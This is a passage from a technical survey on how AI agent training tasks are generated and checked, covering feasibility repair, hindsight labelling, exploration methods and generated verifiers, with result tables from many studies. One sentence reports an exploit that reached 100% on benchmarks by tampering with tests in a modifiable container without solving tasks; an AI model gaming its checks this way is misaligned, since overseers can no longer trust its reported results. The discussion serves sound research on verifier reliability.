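| GPT-5, told to check | 50.6 | 48.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.5 | 11.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, told to check | 58.5 | 42.2 |

GPT-5 rarely stopped even when the text alone revealed the conflict, so missing information can't fully explain the problem. Adding one prompt made a large difference without lowering the model's success on ordinary tasks, so much of the problem seems to be that it acts without checking. Even with the prompt, both models missed more than half of the conflicts with the screen.

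Planning before acting can help too. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made 1,036 tasks infeasible by removing tools that every successful attempt had used. In a sample that people checked, about 95% were impossible. The models were told to stop if a required tool was missing, but GPT-5.5 continued on 23.5% of the tasks and the smallest model tested, Qwen3.5-9B, on 73.9%. When one model planned the task and another carried it out, the best pair continued on only 2.6%. The planner has to list the tools that a task needs, which makes a missing one easier to notice. Missing tools are relatively easy to detect, however, because the agent has the full list of available tools, whereas it has no list of everything that might be wrong with an order.

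Stronger models than those in these studies now exist, so current error rates may be lower. Even a stronger model would need access to the environment's state, because greater ability doesn't remove the limit on text-only judges.

### Repairing infeasible robot tasks

The studies above start with tasks that researchers designed. In *FATE*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how many of the robot tasks a model invents are feasible. Each task consists of an instruction, a simulated scene, and settings for the programs that plan or learn the robot's movements. A task counts as feasible if the scene is valid and the robot can complete the task in simulation.

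| Method | Valid scene (%) | Executable in a valid scene (%) | Feasible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 41.5 | 30.4 | 12.6 |
| GenSim-V2, an earlier generator | 58.2 | 51.2 | 29.8 |
| FATE, scene repair only | 93.8 | 69.7 | 65.4 |
| FATE, full method | 97.5 | 94.5 | 92.1 |

The last column is the product of the other two. Without checking, about one task in eight was feasible. Some failures were visible before the robot moved, such as a pot too small for its ingredient, while others appeared only when the robot tried the task. For opening a sliding window, repairing the scene in advance gave a feasibility rate of 20.6%, because the difficulty lay in the window's friction and movement. The full method reached about 88%.

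FATE first has a model check the scene for problems, such as an object that is out of reach or doesn't allow the intended action. It fixes these and runs the task in simulation. If a step fails, it changes the scene or the robot's settings and tries again. For a task about heating food in a microwave, it replaced a raw egg with a ready meal, then resized an object that wouldn't fit inside. It repaired 298 of 333 infeasible tasks, so discarding them all would have lost many that were close to workable.

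The 92.1% may be somewhat too high, because FATE repairs tasks until they pass checks much like those that produce the final score. Its checker had an F1 score of 0.88 overall on failures that people had labeled, and 0.83 for problems that arise during movement. The definition of feasibility also depends on the robot's learning program, so some tasks that count as infeasible may be possible with a better one.

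FATE can also change the environment to suit the task, which only a simulator allows. A developer generating tasks for a real shop can't add a red mug to its stock to make an instruction possible. They would have to know which mugs the shop has and change the instruction to ask for one of those, such as a blue one.

### Where general knowledge is enough

Language models are trained on a lot of text about popular websites and programs, so they don't always need more information about one before proposing a task. In *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) had models propose practice tasks for web agents. The name of a well-known site such as Amazon was enough. For less common sites, including ones that researchers host themselves, the models needed more context, such as screenshots from a user's session.

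Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Internet-Scale Training For Agents*, provide stronger evidence for the value of general knowledge. They gave models only the address of a website and asked them to write a task for it. Human workers then tried the tasks on 100 sites and reported completing 75% of those written by Llama 3.1 70B, 85% of those by GPT-4o and 89% of those by Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only 54% of the tasks that human annotators wrote were feasible. On less popular sites, the feasible share fell to about 40% for human-written tasks but stayed above 80% for model-written ones.

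This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding about less common sites, but the two studies used different kinds of site. Trabucco and colleagues chose public websites, whose addresses often suggest their purpose. A self-hosted copy of a shop or forum may contain products and posts that appear nowhere in a model's training data. The contrast with FATE's 12.6% also makes sense, because most public websites have similar menus and search boxes, whereas a robot's success can depend on the exact size of a pot.

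General knowledge is therefore more useful for predicting what a kind of software can do than what one copy of it contains. A model can partly avoid this limit by writing instructions that fit almost any state, such as "Find the cheapest item in stock". Any shop with something to sell can satisfy that request, and a program can check the answer. But a dataset limited to such instructions would leave out many everyday requests, because customers usually want help with a particular order.

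## Exploring the environment before writing the instruction

To write a useful request about a particular order, a model needs information about which orders exist. One way to provide it is to let an agent act in the environment first and write the instruction afterward.

### Describing what already happened

*Hindsight labelling* means writing an instruction to fit a trajectory that already exists. Suppose an agent in the small shop looks up Ana's orders and cancels order 103 for no particular reason. A model then reads the record of these actions and writes "Cancel Ana's lamp order". The instruction and the record together make a training example.

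Hindsight labelling reverses the order of Self-Instruct. It samples a trajectory $\tau$ from an exploring agent and then an instruction $g$ from a labelling model:

$$\tau \sim p_{\text{explore}}(\tau), \qquad g \sim p_{\text{label}}(g \mid \tau).$$

Instruction backtranslation applies the same reversal to web passages instead of trajectories. A precedent is Hindsight Experience Replay, a 2017 reinforcement learning method that turns a failed attempt at one goal into a successful example of whatever goal the agent did reach. Its goals were observations of the environment, so a program could determine the new goal exactly. A label in ordinary language, however, has to come from a model, which can get it wrong.

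Because the agent has already carried out the trajectory, an accurate label gives an instruction that refers to things that exist and to a goal that some actions can reach. These are two of the four requirements for a usable task, and they hold only for the state in which the agent started.

The guarantee holds only if the label is accurate. Suppose the agent tries to cancel order 102, gets an error because the lamp has shipped, and stops. A labelling model could mistakenly write "Cancel Ben's lamp order", which is impossible. Even an accurate label can be useless. "Look up Ben's orders, then Ana's, then Ben's again" may describe a trajectory correctly, but nobody would ask for it.

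### Attempting the label

Murty, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *BAGEL*, improved poor labels by having an agent attempt them. The same language model, an instruction-tuned PaLM 2, does every step with different prompts:

1. It explores for up to 15 actions without an instruction.
2. It writes an instruction for the resulting trajectory.
3. It judges whether the trajectory fits the instruction. If so, the pair becomes a demonstration.
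4. If not, it attempts the instruction in a fresh copy of the environment and returns to step 2 with the new trajectory.

The process stops after five rounds if no pair passes. In the shop, an agent exploring aimlessly might open Ana's orders and end on order 104. The label "Cancel Ana's mug order" would be wrong, since the agent canceled nothing. But if the agent then tried to follow that label, it would cancel order 104, and the next label could describe that correctly.

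If $p_{k-1}(\tau')$ is the probability of a trajectory $\tau'$ after $k-1$ rounds, then after one more round

$$p_k(\tau) = \sum_{\tau',\, g'} p_{k-1}(\tau')\; p_{\text{label}}(g' \mid \tau')\; p_{\text{agent}}(\tau \mid g').$$

A trajectory becomes more common if the model often writes instructions that lead to it. Aimless clicking gradually disappears because few instructions would reproduce it. A likely drawback of the same formula is that unusual tasks also become rarer as habitual ones become more common.

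Murty and colleagues tested the method on MiniWoB++, a collection of small artificial web pages. They used the ten tasks that were hardest for the unaided model and started from 60 trajectories for each. For comparison, they started from 60 instructions that the model wrote after seeing only the opening page. They put the most relevant demonstrations in the agent's prompt rather than training on them.

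| Demonstrations | Score without further rounds | Score with up to five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | |
| Starting from instructions | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| Starting from trajectories | 53.0 | 61.0 |

Starting from instructions or from trajectories made little difference until the model began relabelling, after which starting from trajectories led by 5 points. On ToolQA, a set of questions that require tools such as databases and calculators, the best version started from instructions and gained only about 2 points.

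Part of the benefit comes simply from seeing valid actions. In one test, an agent scored 40.9 with no demonstrations, 41.4 when the researchers paired the trajectories with the wrong instructions, and 42.2 with the correct pairs. Knowing how the pages work also reduced errors. On a date-picking task, invalid actions per attempt fell from an average of 1.3 to 0.1.

Many of the labels that passed the filter were still wrong, so the model did not check its own labels reliably. When the researchers removed the demonstrations that did not achieve their instructions, the MiniWoB++ score rose by another 7 points.

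The demonstrations were also narrow. For a flight-booking task, they all booked flights in December, while the test used dates from the whole year. The score on that task rose only from 5% to 15%. For questions about scientific papers, the model explored with general queries and descriptive answers, but the test questions required specific numbers. No agent answered any of them correctly. Murty and colleagues suggest that even sparse information about what users will ask could help.

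### Stopping aimless exploration early

A real website offers far more possibilities than a MiniWoB++ page. If each page allows 20 actions, there are about 10 trillion sequences of ten actions, and nearly all of them are pointless. To narrow the search, *NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) relies on the observation that a complex instruction usually consists of simpler ones, so the beginning of a useful trajectory should already accomplish something a person could name.

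After every four actions, a model writes an instruction for the trajectory so far, and the same model, given a different prompt, judges whether the two match. If they match, the program saves the pair and lets the agent continue, up to 40 actions; otherwise it ends the episode. In the shop, the label could be "Find Ana's pending orders" after four actions and "Cancel Ana's lamp order" after eight. One episode can therefore yield several examples of increasing length. The exploring agent also receives a description of a plausible user of the site, so that the episodes vary.

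The saved actions may include detours, so a model then looks at each saved page and chooses a new action that suits the final instruction. This makes the example more purposeful, but the new actions, unlike the original ones, may not lead to the pages that follow them in the record.

In a controlled comparison, the researchers used GPT-4o mini to generate data in two ways and trained Llama 3.1 8B on equal numbers of examples. For one dataset, GPT-4o mini wrote instructions after seeing a site's landing page and a persona, then tried to carry them out. For the other, it used NNetNav. Another variant kept NNetNav's instructions but had GPT-4o mini attempt them from scratch.

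| Training data | MiniWoB++ reward | WebArena success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 1.0 |
| Instructions written first | 0.28 | 4.2 |
| NNetNav instructions, new attempts | 0.36 | 6.0 |
| NNetNav instructions and trajectories | 0.48 | 7.2 |

The better instructions account for 1.8 points of NNetNav's 3-point lead on WebArena, and its trajectories account for the rest. The instructions may help partly because they mention things a landing page doesn't show. A model that saw only the front page of a code-hosting site would have no basis for writing an instruction about Eric Bailey's contributions to a project called byteblaze.

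The pruning saved a lot of computation. More than 60% of WebArena episodes had ended after 16 actions, and 65% of MiniWoB++ episodes had ended after four, typically because those actions had failed.

The researchers used Llama 3.1 70B to collect about 10,000 demonstrations from 15 live websites and the five WebArena sites. About a tenth of these had more than 20 actions. Training Llama 3.1 8B on the WebArena demonstrations raised its WebArena score from 1.0% to 16.3%. Training it only on the live-site demonstrations raised the score to 9.5%, so a large part of what the agent learned was specific to the sites it had explored. Llama 3.1 8B also improved from 1.0% to 5.3% after training on 302 demonstrations it had generated itself, which is self-training in the original Self-Instruct sense.

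### Relabelling attempts that went wrong

Exploration can also begin with ordinary Self-Instruct. In Su, Sun and colleagues' *Learn-by-interact* (2025), a model reads documentation for a website or program and writes three tasks per document. An agent attempts each task and often fails. The model then writes new instructions to match what the agent did, a step called *backward construction*.

It does this for every continuous stretch of the trajectory, producing a summary of the steps and a more general statement of their purpose. A trajectory with $n$ actions has $n(n+1)/2$ such stretches, so one with ten actions has 55. If the task was to cancel Ana's lamp order but the agent canceled her mug order, the full trajectory becomes an example of canceling the mug order, and the part before the mistake can become an example of finding Ana's orders.

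For WebArena, 3,967 attempts yielded 32,319 examples. Two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then checked whether each trajectory was sensible and fitted its instruction. Only examples that both accepted remained, leaving 10,456. About two-thirds of the examples failed this check or another filter, even though every trajectory recorded actions actually taken in the environment.

To measure the effect of backward construction, Su and colleagues trained Codestral, a 22-billion-parameter model, with and without it.

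| Training data | WebArena (%) | OSWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| Original tasks and attempts | 10.2 | 5.4 |
| With backward construction | 24.2 | 11.7 |

Backward construction greatly improves results on WebArena, but some of the gain may come from having more examples, since the method produces many from each attempt. In a separate comparison that held the amount of text constant, trajectories with fewer than five steps gave a WebArena score of 13.5%, while those with ten or more gave 10.6%. A mixture of short, medium and long trajectories did best, at 15.4%. Short trajectories may be more useful than long ones because the same few steps occur in many tasks.

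Documentation alone helped much less than examples of interaction. Adding relevant documents to the prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's WebArena score from 35.8% to 36.9%, while adding examples from the full method raised it to 48.0%. The prompts with examples also used a better retrieval method, which accounts for part of the difference.

### A direct test against Self-Instruct

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *OS-Genesis*, compared explored tasks with a version of Self-Instruct adapted to phones and websites. Their own method has five steps:

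1. A program clicks, scrolls and types its way through an app or website according to fixed rules. GPT-4o supplies text for input fields. The program saves the screen before and after each action.
2. GPT-4o describes each change as a small instruction, such as "click the dropdown to display options".
3. GPT-4o imagines a larger task that could include this step, such as configuring the application's settings.
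4. GPT-4o attempts the larger task in the environment, which produces a full trajectory.
5. GPT-4o grades the trajectory from 1 to 5 for completeness and coherence, based on the list of steps and the last three screens.

Only the single action in the first step has certainly happened. The larger task goes beyond it and may turn out to be impossible, so the attempt in the fourth step is also a test. A failed attempt can still contain useful steps, so the method keeps it but uses it less often in training. If trajectory $i$ has grade $R_i$, its probability of selection is

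$$P(i) = \frac{R_i}{\sum_k R_k},$$

which makes a trajectory with a grade of 5 five times as likely to appear as one with a grade of 1. The grades agreed well with people's, with rank correlations of about 0.8.

For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o write tasks from an app's opening screens and some example tasks, an approach they call task-driven. For the Self-Instruct version, they added tasks that GPT-4o wrote after seeing three of those instructions at a time. GPT-4o also attempted all of these tasks. The task-driven and OS-Genesis datasets each had 1,000 trajectories, and the Self-Instruct dataset had 1,500. The table shows the results of training three small models on each dataset. AndroidWorld consists of tasks on a simulated phone.

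| Model and test | No training (%) | Task-driven (%) | With Self-Instruct (%) | OS-Genesis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, AndroidWorld | 0.89 | 6.25 | 9.82 | 17.41 |
| InternVL2-8B, AndroidWorld | 2.23 | 4.46 | 5.36 | 16.96 |
| InternVL2-4B, AndroidWorld | 0.00 | 4.02 | 7.14 | 15.18 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, WebArena | 7.47 | 7.05 | 5.39 | 10.79 |
| InternVL2-8B, WebArena | 0.00 | 4.56 | 7.05 | 9.96 |
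| InternVL2-4B, WebArena | 0.00 | 4.98 | 5.81 | 7.88 |

OS-Genesis led in all six comparisons, despite using a third less data than Self-Instruct. Its leads amounted to only a few tasks. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the lead was eight or nine of 112 tasks on AndroidWorld and 13 of 241 on WebArena. But such a consistent lead across models and tests is unlikely to be due to chance.

The datasets also differed in ways other than exploration. The Self-Instruct phone tasks took 3.4 steps on average, compared with 5.6 for OS-Genesis, so they may have been too easy. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the task-driven phone tasks also took 5.6 steps, and OS-Genesis had the shortest web tasks. OS-Genesis instructions were also about twice as long as those in the other two datasets. For phone tasks they averaged 18 words, close to the human average of 19, so some of the gain may come from more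 detailed wording.

Human-written instructions did not solve the problem either. Sun and colleagues took 500 from an existing dataset, matched them to the available apps, and had GPT-4o attempt them. Models trained on the resulting trajectories did worse than models trained on the same number from OS-Genesis. They suggest that some of the human-written tasks did not fit the current state of the apps. When people also carried out the tasks, models trained on their demonstrations did better than models trained on OS-Genesis trajectories, though the OS-Genesis models still reached more than 80% of that performance.

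The scores for OS-Genesis, NNetNav and Learn-by-Interact are out of date as measures of what agents can do. In September 2025, *Scaling Synthetic Task Generation for Agents via Exploration* (Ramrakhya, Szot and colleagues, 2025) listed an agent that scored 73.3% on AndroidWorld. The comparisons are still useful because each trains the same model on different data.

### Using exploration as background for new tasks

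A hindsight label describes only what the explorer did. AutoPlay, a method from Ramrakhya and colleagues, instead uses what a trajectory reveals about the environment to write many new tasks. If an explorer opens a calendar and sees a meeting with John on Tuesday, the model can propose moving that meeting, deleting it or adding another, although the explorer did none of these things.

The explorer receives summaries of its earlier visits to the app and an instruction to find something new. The task-writing model then receives one trajectory and one of several guidelines. For example, one guideline calls for tasks that create, edit or delete items in the app.

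Since nobody has carried out the new tasks, AutoPlay has to test whether they are feasible. An agent built on GPT-4o attempts each one, and GPT-4o, prompted separately, judges the result from the screens and actions. Of about 20,000 Android tasks, the agent completed about 8,000. Some of the other 12,000 may also be feasible, since the agent succeeded on only 43.1% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, which have known solutions.

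Ramrakhya and colleagues compared AutoPlay with two other generators. One wrote tasks without exploring, using opening screens, guidelines and detailed descriptions of each app that the researchers had written by hand. The other, called iterative exploration, proposed a short goal, carried it out, proposed the next one, and then summarised up to seven of them as one long task. This is close to hindsight labelling. Each generator produced 5,000 tasks, and the researchers used the successful attempts to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 19.5% before training.

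| Generator | Tasks that the agent completed (%) | AndroidWorld after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No exploration | 21.3 | 28.8 |
| Iterative exploration | 56.4 | 21.6 |
| AutoPlay without guidelines | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| AutoPlay | 46.0 | 38.2 |

Iterative exploration produced the most feasible tasks, but the agent trained on them was the weakest. The researchers explain that joining short goals produced easy and rather similar tasks. Success rate is therefore a poor measure of a task generator, because generating only simple tasks can raise it.

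The table also shows that exploration alone was not enough, since AutoPlay without guidelines did no better than the generator that had guidelines but did not explore. Without exploration, the model often invented details, and only about 1,070 of its tasks yielded training data, compared with 2,300 for the full AutoPlay. Without guidelines, the tasks were nearly as feasible as the full AutoPlay's but taught the agent much less. One reason for caution is that Ramrakhya and colleagues built the competing generators themselves, following other groups' methods.

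### Testing hindsight labels again

*CuES* (Mai, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) keeps hindsight labelling but adds a new attempt at every labelled task. Its explorer records the actions it has tried in each environment and favours new ones. A model reads 30 consecutive steps at a time, looks for stretches that accomplish something, and writes a goal for each, along with the actions that achieved it. The model also rates its confidence in each goal, and the method drops goals rated below 0.7. Another agent then repeats the task with those actions as a guide, and a judge accepts the task only if the attempt fully succeeds.

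This test roughly measures how often hindsight labelling's guarantee holds in practice. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, 61.6% of the labelled tasks passed. In WebShop, a simulated online store, only 16.7% passed, even though the agent had a list of actions to follow. The agent and the judge can make mistakes, so not every rejected task was impossible. But a method without this test would have kept all the rejected tasks.

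The model's confidence was not a reliable substitute for trying the task. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 increased the pass rate to 67.3% in AppWorld but lowered it to 10.4% in WebShop.

Reinforcement learning on tasks from CuES raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 14.3% to 45.2% on AppWorld and from 23.7% to 64.1% on WebShop. Mai and colleagues mainly compare these scores with those of untrained or larger models, so the results show that the tasks are useful for training, but not how much of the gain depends on exploration.

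The more recent *OS-Helix* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) explores only briefly but starts from many different states. It pairs desktop programs with real files they can open, such as a slide editor with a presentation. An agent looks around each setup and proposes a task that fits the file. It uses a record of earlier tasks to favor functions they didn't cover. A separate agent then writes a check for the final result.

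Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its score on a corrected version of OSWorld rose from 46.5% to 62.75%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 66.44%. These gains combine the effects of the tasks, a strong teacher, and new training in when to write code instead of clicking. The skills carried over to other programs, since supervised training still gave 62.31% after the researchers removed all examples from the nine kinds of application in the test.

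### What exploration costs and misses

Exploration requires many more model calls than writing a list of tasks. In the CuES experiments, the explorer made 500 visits of up to 30 steps each, for a total of up to 15,000 steps, before any testing. Su and colleagues list the number of calls as one of the two main limitations of Learn-by-Interact, along with its need for documentation, which may be incomplete or missing.

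Exploration can also cause damage. An agent that cancels order 103 while exploring has canceled a real order unless it is working in a copy of the shop. The agent also needs a copy to try the instruction again, because order 103 is no longer pending after the first attempt. For live websites, Murty and colleagues banned logins and submissions in NNetNav and limited the number and speed of their agents. These restrictions protect the sites but exclude tasks such as buying something or posting a comment.

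OS-Helix limits its explorer to opening, clicking, scrolling and stopping, which also limits what the explorer can learn. In the shop, an agent that only looked at orders would see that Ben had bought a lamp, but not that the cancellation tool rejects shipped orders. It could therefore propose "Cancel Ben's lamp order" even if the lamp had shipped. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their generated tasks may be infeasible.

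The explorer's ability sets another limit. The gains from adding more OS-Genesis data levelled off, which Sun and colleagues attribute partly to GPT-4o's difficulty in completing the tasks. AutoPlay lost many tasks that involved precise text editing, date pickers or several apps for the same reason. On desktop computers, it also rarely proposed tasks that used several programs, command-line scripts or web searches. Ramrakhya and colleagues blame this on a lack of variety in the human-written guidelines.

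Even thorough exploration shows only what users can do in an environment, not what they want to do. For example, a shop's database can show that Ana has two pending orders, but not which one she is likely to cancel. Mai and colleagues gave their explorer a list of important concepts from the environment's description. In WebShop, this raised the pass rate from 16.7% to 21.1% and made the tasks more varied, but less like the original tasks.

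## Checking tasks by executing them

Exploration shows what an environment contains, but a model that uses this knowledge can still write faulty tasks. AutoPlay and CuES therefore have an agent attempt each task and a language model judge the attempt. A program can judge the attempt instead if it can read the environment's state. The model that writes the task can also write this program, along with a solution for testing the program.

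### What a successful run proves

Let $V(s)$ be 1 if a verifier passes state $s$ and 0 otherwise. As before, $G_x(s)$ is 1 if the state satisfies instruction $x$. A passing run proves that some available actions lead from the starting state $s_0$ to a state $s_n$ with $V(s_n) = 1$, but not that $G_x(s_n) = 1$, because $G_x$ depends on what the instruction means.

A verifier gives a *false positive* when it passes an attempt that did not do what the instruction asks, and a *false negative* when it fails an attempt that did. The table shows three possible verifiers for "Cancel Ana's lamp order" in the small shop, where the lamp order is number 103.

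| The verifier passes an attempt if | Problem |
|---|---|
| At least one of Ana's orders is canceled | It passes an agent that cancels her mug order instead. |
| Order 103 is canceled | It passes an agent that cancels all of Ana's orders. |
| Order 103 is canceled and nothing else has changed | It fails every correct attempt, because canceling the order also raises the stock of lamps. |

Running a correct solution exposes the fault in the last verifier, but exposing the faults in the other two requires running a wrong solution.

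### Tasks that come with their own tests

Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, had one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write tasks and then learn from them. As the *challenger*, the model first uses the environment's tools, for example to look up a customer and their orders. It then writes a task with four parts:

- an instruction in ordinary language
- a verification function, which is a Python program that inspects the result and returns pass or fail
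- an example solution, in code, that should pass
- three failure cases, also in code, that make plausible mistakes and should fail

In one task, a customer called Olivia Nguyen wants to return a skateboard and get the refund through PayPal. The verification function looks up her order to check which item the agent returned and which payment method it used for the refund. A failure case could return the right item but send the refund to a credit card.

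A program resets the database and runs all the code. If something goes wrong, the challenger receives the error and can revise the task. The same model then attempts the accepted tasks as the *executor*, and the verification function determines its reward.

To find out what each part contributes, the researchers generated tasks for the simulated store in τ-bench with two, three or all four parts. The table shows how many tasks were kept and the most common problem among them.

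| Requirement | Tasks that survive (%) | Main remaining fault |
|---|---|---|
| The verification function runs | 47.7 | The task is impossible, for example because the order does not exist. |
| The example solution also passes | 9.5 | The verification function is too lenient. |
| The failure cases also fail | 5.2 | The instruction leaves out necessary information. |

At the final rate, producing 800 tasks would take about 15,000 attempts.

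One of the researchers read 50 of the executor's attempts for each version. "False negative" was defined broadly as any attempt that earned no reward because the task was impossible or ambiguous or the verification function was wrong. Requiring a passing solution greatly reduced false negatives but increased false positives. After the failure cases were added, the sample still had many false negatives but no false positives, although with only 50 attempts the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 6%.

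False positives increased because requiring a passing solution favors lenient verifiers. A verifier that accepts everything always meets this requirement, while a strict one meets it only if the model also wrote a correct solution. Suppose a share $\lambda$ of the verifiers accept everything, and the model's solution passes a strict verifier with probability $q$. Among the tasks that survive, the share with a lenient verifier is then

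$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)\,q}.$$

If $\lambda$ is 5% and $q$ is 15%, the lenient share rises from 5% to 26%. In one surviving task, the customer wanted to exchange a steel water bottle for a glass one, but the verification function checked only that the order had been modified, so exchanging any item would have passed. Some functions passed an agent that did nothing. The failure cases catch such functions, because a verifier that accepts everything accepts the failure cases too.

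None of these filters can detect an incomplete instruction, because none of the code reads the instruction. One accepted task was to return a thermostat, but the instruction contained nothing that would help an agent find the customer's account. The example solution worked because the challenger had already looked up the order number. In the small shop, "Cancel Ana's pending order" could also pass, even though Ana has two pending orders. All the code behaves as intended if the solution cancels order 103, the verifier requires that, and the failure cases cancel something else. But an agent that cancels Ana's other pending order gets no reward.

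One remedy is to test the instruction on an agent that has not seen the solution. In the procedure from *HERA* (2026), a separate solver attempts the task with only the instruction and the public tools. A model writes the verification rules before the solver starts, so they can't just describe what the solver did. The procedure accepts a task only if the solver succeeds. This should remove many incomplete instructions, although a solver choosing between Ana's two orders would guess correctly half the time. The procedure also discards valid tasks that are too hard for the solver.

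Heavy filtering can also make the tasks more alike. With Llama-3.1-8B as the challenger, the tasks' solutions varied less in length after filtering. With Llama-3.1-70B, the distribution of lengths barely changed, presumably because the larger model wrote fewer faulty tasks.

### Training with and without a stronger teacher

The main comparison is with Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE), an earlier method from two of the same researchers. PAE's proposer writes instructions from the tool documentation and the first observation, such as a website's opening page, without exploring further. A model then judges each attempt by reading a record of it. In this comparison, Llama-3.1-8B both proposed the tasks and judged the attempts.

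The researchers used four environments. Calculation provides tools for tasks such as decoding messages and checking DNA sequences. Web Browsing uses artificial pages. Retail and Airline are the two customer service settings in τ-bench. Llama-3.1-8B trained on its own successful attempts for self-improvement, and on attempts by Llama-3.1-70B for distillation. The table shows success rates on existing test tasks.

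| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Calculation (%) | Web Browsing (%) | Retail (%) | Airline (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 16.2 | 8.9 | 2.5 | 12.0 |
| Self-improvement, PAE | 27.6 | 14.0 | 9.8 | 0.0 | 12.9 |
| Self-improvement, executable tasks | 31.8 | 44.9 | 13.0 | 4.2 | 23.5 |
| Distillation, PAE | 44.3 | 45.6 | 23.7 | 6.7 | 30.1 |
| Distillation, executable tasks | 43.2 | 50.0 | 28.9 | 6.7 | 32.2 |

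Using executable tasks nearly doubled the average score in self-improvement, while PAE barely changed it. With a stronger teacher, the two methods' average scores were only 2.1 points apart.

The main reason is that the two kinds of training use the verdicts differently. In self-improvement, the verdicts decide which attempts the model learns from, so each false positive adds a failed attempt to the training data. For distillation, Zhou and colleagues trained on all of the teacher's attempts, successful or not, so the verdicts had no effect and the small remaining gap reflects differences in the instructions. When they kept only the teacher's successful attempts, the average fell from 32.2% to 27.8%. Some of that drop may come from having less data, but Zhou and colleagues suggest that a strong model's failed attempts can still be useful, for instance because it reasons about its mistakes.

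Zhao and colleagues also relied on a teacher for NexForge, which has executable workspaces but no verifier for individual tasks. They kept incomplete attempts that showed useful work. Training on 3,600 command-line tasks raised the score of the base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a command-line benchmark, from 22.5% to 52.0%.

PAE did best in Calculation, where it gained 7.3 points in self-improvement and was slightly ahead in distillation. This environment is fully observable, because the tool documentation contains nearly everything a task writer needs. For example, a model can write a complete task by putting an encoded message directly into the instruction. In Retail, the documentation describes a tool for returning items but does not list anyone's orders, so PAE's instructions were often vague or impossible to carry out.

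The comparison with PAE does not isolate the effect of execution, because the challenger also explored the environment and PAE's proposer did not. Exploration may explain much of the gain from executable tasks in self-improvement. More than 60% of that total gain came from Web Browsing, where the verification function only compared the agent's answer with a stored one and PAE's proposer had seen only the opening page.

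PAE had also worked well in its original setting, where Zhou and colleagues first trained LLaVa, a 7-billion-parameter model, on demonstrations by Claude 3 Sonnet. The same Claude model then proposed tasks and judged each attempt from its final answer and last three screenshots. Practice on these tasks raised LLaVa's success rate from 14.9% to 22.3% on tasks from 13 real websites, and from 18.0% to 24.6% on an easier version of WebArena. The judge disagreed with people on only 8.6% of attempts. Checking a screenshot to see whether a shopping cart contains the right product is often easier than finding the product and putting it there.

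The researchers also had Claude 3 Sonnet write code to check the results, which worked less well. The code, which nobody had tested on a working solution, often contained invented criteria, such as a web address that did not exist, and most tasks became impossible to learn. A program is therefore not automatically a better verifier than a model that looks at the result.

### How often generated verifiers are wrong

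More recent models still write unreliable verifiers. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write verifiers for 222 agent tasks and ran them on 4,993 hidden solutions. Depending on the model, the verifiers accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones. GPT-6-astra did best overall, accepting 67.4% of valid solutions and rejecting 94.6% of invalid ones. Tasks that depend on an environment's state were the hardest. On average, verifiers accepted only 27.7% of valid solutions to these tasks, compared with 79.2% for tasks that only required the right tool calls.

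In the records the researchers analyzed, about 90% of the wrongly rejected solutions came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task. In one task, a bank customer wanted to close a credit card. GPT-6-astra wrote a list of permitted operations but left out a harmless query about the customer's past disputes. All nine valid solutions used that query, so the verifier rejected them all. The model had tested its verifier on its own solution, but that solution also left out the query. The test never passed because the model had reached its limit for running code.

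Self-Challenging Agents requires an example solution that passes the verifier. This filters out verifiers that reject everything, but not those that accept only the approach used in the example. Reinforcement learning with such a verifier makes the model less likely to use other correct approaches. Yin and colleagues suggest testing verifiers on several different valid solutions.

Some requirements don't appear in the instruction. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refund that company policy allows only after the customer confirms it. The paper's system gives the verifier's author a library of such rules, a list of the evidence the verifier will receive, and general principles for writing verifiers. On a newer version of τ-bench, the verifiers' chance-corrected agreement with the official verdicts rose from 0.56 to 0.79. On command-line tasks not used to design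 the system, it rose only from 0.34 to 0.47.

Verifiers written by people have similar faults. Zhang and colleagues cite a review in which 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. The reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks because their tests could reject valid solutions. An agent may also be able to tamper with the tests. One exploit scored 100% on three well-known benchmarks without solving any tasks, because the tests ran in a container that the agent could modify.

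When a strong model fails a test, the test may be at fault. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 verifier defects, 24 of which caused false negatives. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. They recommend inspecting the verifier when several separately written solutions agree on an answer that differs from the stored one. The solutions could also share a mistake.

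### Running the tool calls

For some tasks, a model does not have to invent a test, because the answer is itself something a program can run. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *APIGen*, generated training data for tool calls this way. They collected 3,673 working tools, most of them public web services. A language model received descriptions of one or more tools and some examples, then wrote a user's request and the calls that would answer it. Each example had to pass three checks:

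1. The output has the right format and uses only tools and arguments that exist.
2. The calls run without an error.
3. Another language model judges that the calls and their results fit the request.

The last check is necessary because a call can run without an error and still not answer the request. If the user asks for the weather in Palo Alto and Paris, a single call for Palo Alto runs but leaves out Paris. The researchers generated 40,000 examples with each of four models, and the results show how common this problem is.

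| Model that wrote the examples | Ran without an error | Of those, judged not to fit the request (%) | Passed all three checks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
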